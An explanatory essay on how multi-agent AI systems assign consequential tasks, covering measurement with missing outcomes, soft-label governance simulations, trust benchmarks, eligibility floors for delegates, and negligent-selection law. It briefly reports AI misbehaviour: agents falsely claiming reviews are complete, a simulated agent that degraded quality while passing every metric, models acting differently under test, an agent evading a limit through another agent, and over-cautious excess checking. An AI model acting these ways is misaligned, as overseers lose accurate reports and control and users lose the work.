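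When an allocator improves, the share of wrong choices and the amount of lost quality can change by different amounts. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) replayed benchmark results to simulate a company that assigns language models to different kinds of work on a fixed budget. When the company relied on its raw logs, it chose a different model for 63.7% of the workloads than it would have chosen using the true quality figures. Partially correcting the logs reduced this only to 59.3%, but recovered about a quarter of the lost quality.

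### The missing result

Calculating any of these measures requires knowing what would have happened if another agent had done the task, but the allocator normally sees only the result from the agent it chose. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where doctors give the definitive test for a disease only to some patients.

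Comparing agents' past success rates can be misleading, since the allocator may have given them different work. Suppose there are 100 easy and 100 hard tasks. A strong agent succeeds at 99% of easy tasks and 90% of hard ones, and a weak agent at 97% and 70%. The allocator sensibly gives the weak agent 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, and the strong agent the rest. The weak agent then has a higher overall success rate, 94.3% compared with 90.9%, only because most of its tasks were easy. An operator who relied on these rates would send the hard tasks to the weak agent, which fails at 30% of them, compared with 10% for the strong agent.

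Four methods can supply some of the missing results:

| Method | Main cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation from logged choices | Little, if the allocator recorded its probabilities | Agents that rarely or never got the task |
| Random reassignment of low-stakes work | Some worse results on minor tasks | Consequential tasks may differ |
| Shadow runs | Doing the work at least twice | A copy of the environment may be unrealistic |
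| Test tasks with known answers | Writing and updating the tests | Tests may not resemble real work |

### Estimation from logged choices

If the allocator chose partly at random and recorded the probabilities, an analyst can correct the log by dividing each success by the chance that the agent would get that kind of task. In the example, the weak agent had a 90% chance of getting an easy task and a 10% chance of getting a hard one:

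weak agent: (87.3 / 0.9 + 7 / 0.1) / 200 = 83.5%

strong agent: (9.9 / 0.1 + 81 / 0.9) / 200 = 94.5%

These are the success rates the agents would have had if each had done all 200 tasks, and the strong agent's is higher. But each of the weak agent's ten hard tasks now counts as ten tasks, so one more failure among them would lower its estimated success rate by 5 percentage points. If an allocator never gives an agent consequential tasks, no correction can show how well the agent would do them.

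The probabilities are often missing too. Khosravi and Huo found that estimates from logs worked as well as their own method, which requires extra evaluations, when the estimates used the true probabilities. But none of the datasets they studied recorded these probabilities, and estimating them afterwards gave worse results.

### Random reassignment of low-stakes work

Assigning some tasks by lottery allows a fair comparison of the agents, because neither receives easier work on average. Limiting the lottery to minor tasks keeps the harm small, but the result may not apply to consequential ones. In the example, a lottery over easy tasks would show a gap of 2 percentage points between the agents, but the gap on hard tasks is 20 points. An operator who applied the smaller figure to hard tasks would underestimate the excess harm by a factor of ten.

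A lottery also can't correct a bad method of scoring. Khosravi and Huo studied a log from a recommendation service, with clicks as the score and likes as the outcome the operator cared about. Trusting the log yielded 1.76 fewer likes per 1,000 requests than the best choices. Removing the selection bias perfectly, while still scoring by clicks, yielded 2.01 fewer. Khosravi and Huo explain the larger loss by two biases that had partly cancelled out until one was removed, though the difference may be due to chance. If agents falsely claim that their reviews are complete, scores based on those claims would have a similar problem, because a lottery doesn't correct the claims.

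### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, a second agent does the same task without its result taking effect. This works best when the task is to produce a single answer, because the operator can store the request and run any model on it later. Someone still has to score the answers, and users' ratings can be biased when they choose the model themselves. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of readers who like concise summaries, choose a model known for them and then rate it highly. The paper proves that reruns are enough to estimate each model's value when combined with a small randomised experiment, which shows how users rate answers from a model they didn't choose. The proof doesn't cover tasks with several rounds of interaction.

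In longer tasks, each action changes what the agent sees next. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tested whether recorded runs can stand in for live ones when a different model takes over partway through a software repair. After an early switch, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in about three-quarters of runs, and at most 8% of the recorded steps that followed still applied. Predictions from the logs were wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the live run was a success, while always predicting failure would have been right in two of them.

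Five cases are very few, and the two small models in the study solved at most 3% of the tasks in their original runs. But the study does show that one shadow run is not enough, because when one of the models restarted from the same point, it departed from its own earlier run at least 90% of the time. An operator needs several runs of each agent to tell whether one is better or was just lucky.

### Test tasks with known answers

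Test tasks let an operator compare every agent on high-stakes work without risking real harm. *EAIR* did this with its solo reviews of the contract, subtracting the chosen reviewer's score from the legal reviewer's. It counted negative differences as zero, so random variation in the scores can only raise this measure.

Tests can also show whether an allocator hands tasks to a person when it should. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes calculating the failure rate among the tasks an agent would keep at each confidence threshold. If the failure rate doesn't fall as the threshold rises, the confidence score doesn't help decide which tasks to hand over.

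The main doubt is whether the tests resemble real work. *RouteJudge* (2026) argues that benchmark scores only partly reflect how well a router serves its users, who also care about cost, speed and style. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

### When an estimate is good enough

An operator doesn't need exact failure rates if every plausible set of rates leads to the same choice. Khosravi and Huo propose a worst-case check that lowers the chosen model's estimated quality and raises its rivals' as far as the evidence allows, then tests whether the chosen model is still the best option. Suppose the chosen agent is estimated to be 95% reliable and its rival 88%. If each estimate could be off by 2 points, the worst case is 93% against 90%, and the operator can stop measuring. If each could be off by 5 points, the worst case is 90% against 93%, so either agent could be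 the better one.

With the scoring error measured in the recommendation log, only 1 of 210 simulated budget decisions passed this check. Better evidence would have helped far more than a better method of choosing.

### Disagreement about stakes

People may agree on the failure rates but disagree about the stakes. If each of the five consequential tasks in the first example could cause 4 units of harm instead of 12, the stakes-weighted share would be 33% instead of 60%. At 50 units each, it would be 86%.

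People who disagree about how much more a consequential task matters than a routine one may still choose the same allocation rule. Suppose one rule misroutes the 5 consequential tasks and another misroutes 30 routine ones, and each misrouting raises the chance of failure by the same amount. The second rule does less excess harm if a consequential task matters more than six times as much as a routine one, so people who put the ratio at 10 and at 1,000 should both prefer it. An operator can therefore report the range of weights over which a conclusion holds. Setting the weights before the results come in also prevents anyone from deciding after a failure that the task was never very important.

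### The rarity of severe failures

Counting actual damage is a poor way to estimate the risk of rare disasters. Suppose an agent fails at one consequential task in 1,000, and each failure does 10,000 units of harm. The expected harm over 200 tasks is 2,000 units, but there is an 82% chance that no failure occurs and the measured harm is zero. If one failure occurs, the measured harm is 10,000 units, five times the expected value.

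Bad assignments are much more common than disasters, so counting bad assignments provides more data. In the contract review, the orchestrator passed over the qualified reviewer in most runs, but the full chain of failures seldom reached final approval. Errors that a later check caught are useful evidence for the same reason. Another approach is to estimate the probability that each piece of work is good, instead of waiting to see whether it fails.

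### Soft-Label Governance

Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, take this approach in a simulation framework called SWARM. Each interaction between agents gets a soft label p, the estimated probability that it is beneficial. The system first calculates a score v between −1 and 1. Progress on the task makes up 40% of the score, and the need for rework, rejections by a checker and the other agent's engagement make up 20% each. It then converts the score:

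p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v))

Two measures follow from these labels:

toxicity = average of (1 − p) over accepted interactions

quality gap = average p of accepted interactions − average p of rejected interactions

For example, if the system accepts interactions with p of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and rejects two with p of 0.5 and 0.3, toxicity and the quality gap are both 0.3. A negative gap would mean that the system tends to accept worse interactions than it rejects.

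Neither measure captures misallocation directly. Toxicity ignores the stakes of individual tasks. If a system accepts a trivial task with a 0.9 probability of a good outcome and a consequential one with a 0.5 probability, swapping the probabilities would leave its toxicity unchanged. With stakes of 1 and 100, however, the swap would reduce expected harm from 50.1 to 10.5. The quality gap compares accepted work with rejected work, not the chosen delegate with the best alternative. In a deployed system, rejected work may also leave no progress or rework to score, which brings back the problem of the missing result.

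Aiersilan and Savitt ran seven scenarios, five times each, with 5 to 10 scripted agents. Each agent was honest, opportunistic, deceptive or openly hostile. The baseline had no governance rules. The strict scenario taxed transactions, audited a quarter of them, reduced reputations over time and froze agents whose toxicity exceeded 0.35. Toxicity was 0.300 in both scenarios, but total welfare was 40% lower under the strict rules (108.50 compared with 181.38).

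Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that strict governance reduced welfare without improving safety. But their strict scenario also had different payoffs, one more opportunistic agent than the baseline, and a hostile agent. Keeping toxicity at 0.300 with worse agents might be a success. They also varied one rule at a time, apparently in the strict scenario. Raising the freezing threshold from 0.35 to 0.65 increased toxicity from 0.300 to 0.327, so freezing agents seems to have helped. Removing the tax lowered toxicity slightly and increased welfare, so the tax seems to have done harm.

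The other scenarios show how toxicity can be misleading on its own. In one with hostile agents, toxicity was 0.308, close to the baseline, but all activity stopped after an early period of exploitation. In another, agents that deliberately stayed just within the limits produced the highest welfare, 354.80, and a toxicity of 0.353. Penalising agents for the harm they caused left toxicity at 0.315 whatever the size of the penalty, because the scripted agents couldn't change their behaviour in response.

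The best argument for soft labels comes from a companion simulation of an agent whose quality declined over 579 interactions. The agent cut its costs by 98% and still passed every hard metric, including acceptance rate and benchmark pass rate. The decline showed up in toxicity, the quality gap and two other soft measures. A pass mark of 0.5 hides this kind of change because work with p of 0.85 and work with p of 0.55 both pass, even though toxicity triples from 0.15 to 0.45.

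Soft labels are only as accurate as the score they are computed from, and Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that they did not calibrate theirs against human judgments. Even a perfect score of 1 gives a p of only 0.88, so toxicity cannot fall below 0.12. In one test, agents told to be safe scored as slightly more toxic because their cautious language looked uncooperative. A fluent wrong answer that caused no rework or rejection could get a high p.

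### Reacting to failure and relying correctly

An allocator that becomes more cautious after a delegate fails can still be too cautious or not cautious enough. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests this with 324 scenarios from 23 kinds of collaboration. In each, a language model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a task, check the work or help a partner. The instructions state all the probabilities and costs, so the best choice at every step can be calculated. The paper measures regret, which is the extra expected cost of a choice compared with the best one, assuming the best decisions afterwards.

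In one scenario, the model must get three jobs done. It can delegate each job to a partner of uncertain quality or pay for a guaranteed backup. The first and third jobs are of the same type, but a software update after the first may change how well the partner does that type of job. If the partner succeeds at the first job, delegating the third has an expected loss of 3.18, less than the backup's price of 3.50. If the partner fails, the expected loss is 5.88, and the backup is better. The result of the second job, which is of a different type, should not affect this choice.

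Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of histories in which the two histories differ in the evidence about the partner. The best choice changes with the evidence in 31 pairs and stays the same in 5. The table shows how often each model correctly changed or kept its choice, and how often both of its choices were the best ones.

| Model | All three decisions optimal (324 scenarios) | Changed or kept its choice correctly (36 pairs) | Both choices optimal (36 pairs) |
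|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 36 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 36 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 36 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 33 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 36 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 35 | 30 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 32 | 29 |

Claude Sonnet 5 changed its choice in the right direction in every pair but made both of the best choices in only 31. In one pair, the best choices were to keep the basic contract after a partner's success and to pay for a performance contract after a failure. Sonnet and Gemini chose the performance contract after a success and an even more expensive guarantee after a failure, so they responded to the evidence but bought too much protection both times.

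Some models also checked too much. In 32 scenarios where a test of the partner wasn't worth its price, Sonnet bought one 29 times and Gemini 26 times, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Of the 108 unnecessary tests the models bought, 61 could not have reduced later costs. Yet Sonnet missed chances to learn about partners from ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice cost slightly more up front but revealed how good a partner was, and Sonnet made that choice only once.

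Here too, models can rank differently by number of errors than by the resulting loss. GPT-6 Luna made 88 wrong decisions and Gemini made 66, but Luna's average regret was lower: 2.96% of the difference between the best and worst options, compared with Gemini's 3.72%. The confidence intervals overlap.

Each model went through each scenario only once. The instructions also supplied probabilities that real allocators seldom know, so the benchmark measures how well a model uses evidence about a partner, not how well it gathers that evidence.

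### Evidence from deployed systems

No one knows how often deployed systems misallocate consequential tasks. The February 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues describes the evidence on failures in deployed multi-agent systems as limited, and says that evaluations of agents' reliability are also limited and lack common standards. Its list of documented reliability problems includes false legal citations and inaccurate medical information from AI systems. The list's multi-agent example is a failure to manage shared resources because of conflicting incentives, not because of a wrong choice of delegate.

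Tests suggest that misrouting could be common, but they don't establish a rate for real use. The contract review and Khosravi and Huo's replay both took place under artificial conditions. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026) examines how well a router matches requests to company agents. As the catalogue of agents grew, the share of requests it routed entirely correctly fell from 39% to 17%. With the full catalogue, 19% of its choices sent a specific request to a general-purpose agent, much as the orchestrator in the contract review favoured the generalist. Drawing up a shortlist of candidates first reduced this to 4%. The figures don't measure how much harm the wrong choices would have done.

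Incident reports can't be used to measure misallocation if they describe only what the chosen agent did. Bengio and colleagues note that it can be hard even to identify when and how a failure occurred in a multi-agent system. To count an incident as misallocation, an investigator would also need to know which other delegates were available and how reliable they were at the task. Operators could record the available delegates, the estimated stakes and the probability of each choice whenever they assign a consequential task. Without such records, a bad assignment may look like an ordinary failure by the agent that received the task.

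## Who may be given a consequential task, and who answers for the choice

Estimates of stakes and reliability prevent harm only if they decide who may receive a task. The framework proposed by Tomašev and colleagues, researchers at Google DeepMind, covers this decision and what follows it, from the first specification of a task to liability for its failure. It is a design, and the paper reports no experiment, so there is no estimate of how much misallocation it would prevent. Its main elements fit into a procedure with six steps:

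1. Classify the task by its stakes.
2. Set an eligibility floor for that class, meaning the least evidence of reliability a delegate must have.
3. Limit the delegate's authority until it has earned more.
4. Require a check before any step that nobody can undo.
5. Pass the task to a person if no delegate qualifies.
6. Record who chose whom, and why.

An allocator should rate a task's stakes before looking at which agents are free. Otherwise, it may be tempted to underrate the task so that one of them qualifies.

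### Stakes classes and eligibility floors

Three of the task characteristics that Tomašev and colleagues list are especially useful for sorting tasks. Criticality is how severe a failure would be, reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects, and verifiability is how easily someone can check the result. A task that is hard to verify needs either a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight. Short, predictable tasks of low criticality can skip the procedure, because running it could cost more than the task is worth.

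An operator could use these characteristics to define three classes:

| Class | Example | Eligible delegates | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Drafting an email | Any agent with the skill | Standing permission |
| Serious but reversible | Changing prices in an online shop | Agents with a record or certificate for this kind of work | Standing permission up to a limit |
| Consequential | Sending a large payment | Agents above a set reliability on this kind of work | Permission for one task, with approval before the irreversible step |

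In the framework, the specification of a task names the certifications that a delegate needs before it can receive the task.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose "safety floors", which apply to the process instead of the agent. These are verification steps that nobody may skip for certain kinds of task, such as financial transactions or handling health data. Agents in a competitive market can win work by leaving out expensive checks, so the rule has to come from outside the market.

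To set an eligibility floor, an organisation can decide how much expected loss it will accept per task:

highest permitted failure rate = accepted expected loss / stakes

### One payment, from invoice to record

Suppose a company receives an invoice for $60,000 from a supplier that says its bank details have changed. The company accepts an expected loss of at most $30 per payment, so the chance of paying the wrong account must be no higher than 0.05%.

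The payment is consequential because the company may never recover money sent to the wrong account. Tomašev and colleagues would divide such a task until someone can verify each part precisely, which they call "contract-first decomposition". Here, the parts are confirming the account details, drafting the payment, and releasing it. Confirming the details should have the same class as the payment itself, even though it changes nothing in the bank account, because a mistake there can send the $60,000 to the wrong account.

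The company also calls the supplier on a number it already had. Suppose this call catches nine out of ten wrong accounts, whichever agent made the mistake. The agent itself may then fail up to 0.5% of the time.

| Candidate | Errors on comparable payments | Expected loss with the call | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments specialist | 2 in 2,000 | $6 | Yes |
| Generalist | 40 in 2,000 | $120 | No |
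| Newcomer | No record | Unknown | No |

The specialist qualifies because its record supports 95% confidence that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. For a $600 invoice, the permitted failure rate would be 5%, and the generalist would qualify without the call.

The specialist still doesn't get full control of the payment. Tomašev and colleagues describe "graduated authority", in which low-trust agents work under caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. Suppose the specialist may release up to $10,000 on its own. For this invoice, it receives permission to read one supplier's record and draft one payment, and that permission expires when the task ends.

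If the specialist passes part of the work to a sub-agent, it can hand over only the access that part requires. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can be capable of a task without knowing enough to judge whether other agents are capable or trustworthy. In that case, a third party would review the proposed handover and decide whether to approve it.

An employee makes the telephone call before the release, and a finance officer then approves the payment. With the specialist, the call prevents $54 of expected loss, which justifies $15 of the employee's time. For the $600 invoice and the generalist, it would prevent only $10.80, less than the call costs.

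Now suppose the specialist's provider replaced its model that morning. The old record no longer shows how reliable the specialist is, and the generalist is below the floor. An orchestrator that had to choose an agent from its list would probably choose the generalist. Under the procedure, the finance officer takes over the whole task. If this delays the payment and incurs a $40 late fee, the fee is still less than the $120 expected loss from using the generalist.

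If the late fee were $500, the generalist would be the better choice even though the floor rules it out. Somebody therefore needs the authority to waive the floor, and should have to record the reason for each waiver. The officer should meet the same standard as an agent, because a person who confirms bank details badly is no safer than software that does.

A task can also go wrong after it is assigned. Tomašev and colleagues would let the system reassign a failed part automatically if its effects are reversible. If an irreversible and highly critical task fails, they would require the system to stop the work or bring in a person.

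Finally, the framework calls for a permanent record of who delegated what to whom. The record would show that the specialist drafted the payment and the officer approved it. To judge whether the choice was reasonable, an investigator would also need the task's class, the other candidates, their estimated failure rates at the time and the reason for any waiver.

### One organisation, a federation and an open network

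The company in this example controls every agent it assigns. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, examine what changes when it doesn't. They wrote the report at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, and they distinguish three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents. Applied to the procedure, the tiers differ as follows:

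| | One organisation | Federation | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for trust | The organisation knows where each agent came from | A shared framework vouches for members | Verification, or no trust at all |
| Who can set a floor for all agents | The organisation | The members or a mediating platform | Nobody |
| Record of the choice | The organisation's own log | Signed logs joined by shared identities | Often only one side's log |
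| Remedy for a mistake | Stop the agent and roll back its work | Cancel within an agreed period, or open a dispute | Often none |

Even within one organisation, an agent can get around an eligibility floor by asking another agent for help. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The generalist, which isn't allowed to release large payments, could ask the specialist to release one, and the specialist might treat the request as an authorised instruction. Reid and colleagues recommend checking the authority for every privileged action when it is taken, since a request from another agent doesn't prove that anyone approved the action.

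In a federation, several organisations deploy agents under common rules, for example in an online marketplace. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 and realises days later that it meant $10,000. The buyer corrects the limit, but the agent checked its authority only at the start of the negotiation, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Another company now relies on the deal, so the buyer can't reverse it alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A final confirmation would have prevented the mistake, and a clearance period before the deal took effect would have given the buyer time to cancel.

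Members of a federation also can't inspect each other's agents, so a shared minimum standard depends on joint tests and on terms that all members define the same way. If one company uses "authorised" to mean approved by a person and another uses it to mean within budget, their agents can both follow the rule and still disagree about whether a payment may go ahead.

In an open network, no authority can make people identify their agents or prove what those agents can do. Reid and colleagues advise treating every outside agent as untrusted, however well it has behaved so far. An organisation can limit what its own agents can do, or adopt voluntary standards for identity and reputation with others, although the infrastructure for these is still immature. The company with the invoice could let an unknown agent search public records for the supplier's address, but shouldn't let it confirm the bank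 account.

Counting endorsements doesn't solve the problem. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, so a thousand recommendations there might come from one person.

An organisation can also misjudge its tier. If it builds a service for human customers and a customer sends an AI agent instead, the system now includes an agent that the organisation doesn't govern. The organisation's floors and logs still cover its own side, but it may be relying on outdated assumptions about the other side.

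Much of this analysis concerns future deployments. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, few were deliberately connecting agents across business functions. Reid and colleagues base their proposed controls on existing research and industry practice, and present them all as optional. They don't measure how much a full set of these controls would reduce harm.

### The cost of checking too much

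More checking isn't always safer, partly because people can review only so much. A reviewer who receives 1,000 approval requests in an eight-hour day has 29 seconds for each. If only the 50 highest-stakes requests reach the reviewer, each can get almost ten minutes.

Overloaded reviewers tend to trust the software and approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skill to notice mistakes. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load per reviewer and slipping known errors into the queue to see how many the reviewer catches. If the load exceeds the maximum, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person has no real control over a decision but is there to take the blame.

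Agents can also check each other too much. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured this with a four-agent survival game. Each agent knew the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team needed all four answers to escape. An agent could spend one of its four coins to solve another agent's puzzle for itself, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password freed every surviving agent, and a wrong one killed the volunteer. If nobody volunteered in a round, the game eliminated one agent at random.

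Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could control when it gave wrong answers. She tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model had five runs with a scripted partner that was always right and ten runs for each of five patterns of failure. She also ran at least 50 separate games per model, in which agents had no memory of earlier games, to measure how much each model checked by default.

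Four models learned to check a reliable team roughly 60% to 85% less. Gemini 2.5 Flash only went from 6.2 checks per game to 5.7, a difference that could be due to chance. It also did worst in every scenario. An agent's score was the number of coins it had left if it escaped. Flash averaged between 0.69 and 1.17, compared with 2.60 to 3.80 for GPT-5.1, which did best. In the scenarios where the partner sometimes failed, 44% of Flash's agents survived, compared with 84% of GPT-5.1's. Of Flash's deaths, 99% happened because nobody volunteered.

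Chen concludes that requiring agents to check as much as possible is not a safety policy. The result supports this where delay is dangerous, but the game builds in that danger by killing an agent whenever the team hesitates. Checking also prevented the mistakes it was meant to prevent. The survival rates and causes of death together imply that about 0.6% of Flash's agents died from a wrong password, compared with 5% of GPT-5.1's. If a wrong answer did more than about ten times as much harm as a death from hesitation, Flash's behaviour would have been safer. Many consequential tasks are like this. For example, a late payment does far less harm than a payment to the wrong account.

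Only one model kept checking at nearly its original rate. It was one of the two smaller models, so its poor results may partly reflect lower ability. The other smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, reduced its checks only slightly, from an already low level. With a reliable partner, it scored higher than both Claude models, which had learned to check much less than they did at first. The score may have depended more on how little a model checked than on whether it learned to trust. The puzzles were simple arithmetic, and Chen treats the comparisons between models as descriptive.

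The experiment also gives a reason not to let an orchestrator rely on its impressions when deciding whether to withdraw authority. After two failures in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57% of its checks at the partner that had failed. When the same two failures were further apart, it directed 24% there, although the second failure was more recent in that case. After a single early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on the partner that had failed, while the two Claude models spread theirs across the team. Under a written rule, the same record would lead to the same decision whichever model was in charge.

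Heavy rules can also do harm, as the transaction tax in Aiersilan and Savitt's simulation seems to have done. Matching checks to each task's stakes avoids much of this harm because most tasks are routine.

### The objection that floors shut out newcomers

A new agent can find it impossible to reach an eligibility floor, however good it is. For the $60,000 payment, it would need to make 598 comparable payments without an error to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 0.5% of the time. It can't build that record if the floor excludes it from such payments.

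Established agents would then keep the work for reasons unrelated to quality. Reid and colleagues call a similar process reputation capture, in which agents with good reputations attract more work, which further improves their reputations. Exclusion can also make the whole system less safe. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on too few kinds of delegate makes failures more likely to happen together.

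A floor applies to a class of tasks, so newcomers can still do routine work, but that work doesn't give them the record they need for the tasks the floor covers. Attestation can replace part of that record if the test resembles the real task.

A better reply is to apply the floor to the whole arrangement instead of the agent alone. The payment example already does this by counting the telephone call. With the call, the agent may fail up to 0.5% of the time. Without it, the limit would be 0.05%, and proving that the agent met it would take 5,990 payments without an error. Adding a second check that caught nine out of ten of the mistakes the call missed would raise the limit to 5%, and 59 payments without an error would be enough to prove that the agent met it.

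The newcomer could prepare those 59 payments in shadow runs alongside the specialist. It could then take on real payments under both checks, and drop the second check once it had built the longer record. At ten such payments a week, it would start real work after six weeks instead of more than a year. The calculation assumes that the second check catches different mistakes from the first, so an agent built on the newcomer's own model would be a poor choice for the second check.

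Reid and colleagues also raise the possibility of evaluating an agent like an apprentice, gathering evidence over time instead of relying on one test before deployment. They caution that an AI system can't face sanctions or answer for its actions as an apprentice can. Someone else has to remain responsible during the trial.

The extra checks cost money, and the operator may see no reason to pay to train a newcomer when the specialist is available. But an operator with only one qualified agent has no good alternative when that agent is busy or its provider changes the model, so training a second one is partly insurance. If a task is so rare that no agent could complete it even 59 times, the operator will have to rely on tests or on people.

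### Responsibility along a chain of agents

If a company's payment goes to the wrong account, there may be three or four agents between the company and the mistake. Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability should follow the chain of contracts. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B would answer to A for C's work, even if C was at fault, and could seek compensation from C.

Long chains would also have "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask a person to renew its authority. This would give B a reason to choose C carefully, provided that someone who can pay compensation is answerable for B. Software can't pay, so Reid and colleagues recommend linking every agent to a named, accountable owner. Sharing login credentials between agents undermines this, because the record then doesn't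 show whose agent acted.

Companies can already write such terms into their contracts, but these proposals don't have the force of law. A contract between A and B also doesn't settle what either owes a stranger injured by C's mistake. That question belongs to tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongful harm.

### Negligent selection

Someone who hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for harm that the contractor negligently causes, but can be liable for their own negligence in choosing the contractor. Section 411 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, applies this rule to work that is dangerous unless done skilfully. If the hirer fails to use reasonable care to choose a competent and careful contractor for such work, the hirer is liable for any physical harm to others that results from that failure. The care required depends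 partly on how much danger others face and whether the work takes special skill.

In *Puckrein v. ATI Transport* (2006), a waste company hired a haulier whose truck had faulty brakes and caused a fatal crash. The haulier's registration and insurance were no longer valid. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that the company had a duty to make reasonable inquiries about such basic matters. This standard is close to judging an allocator by the evidence it could have obtained with little time or money.

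The harm must also result from the defect that made the choice negligent. A company that hires a contractor who lacks the skill for a job is liable under this rule for harm caused by the lack of skill, but not for harm caused only by a moment of inattention. A court applying the same reasoning to an AI agent would need to establish why the agent failed, which can be hard.

The rule on negligent selection is about contractors, who are people or companies. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents. The rule therefore applies most naturally when a company hires another company that does the work with AI. A company that picks a model for its own orchestrator is choosing a tool, and the usual question in negligence is whether it chose and used that tool with reasonable care. When the orchestrator picks the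 sub-agent, no person makes the individual choice, so the question would probably be whether the company set up the orchestrator with reasonable care. Floors and records like those described above would be relevant evidence.

Some legal writers would treat AI more like a human agent. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) argue that the law should hold the people and organisations that use AI programs to objective standards such as reasonable care. Such a duty would easily cover care in selecting the program. But their argument is about how the law should develop, and it doesn't establish that courts already apply negligent selection to the choice of an AI agent.

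Blaming the software is unlikely to be a good defence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice, and ordered the airline to pay. The case concerned the advice given to a customer, not how the airline had selected the chatbot.

### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates part of this choice. Article 26 applies to deployers of high-risk AI systems, meaning organisations that use such systems under their own authority. Deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

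Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets minimum requirements for the human overseer. It doesn't require a deployer to choose the most reliable AI agent for each task, although monitoring may reveal that an agent is unsuitable. It also covers only the Act's high-risk uses, which include many systems for recruitment and credit scoring. A company that uses an agent to pay its suppliers would normally fall outside it, however large the payment.

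The Act entered into force in August 2024, but Article 26, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, doesn't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.
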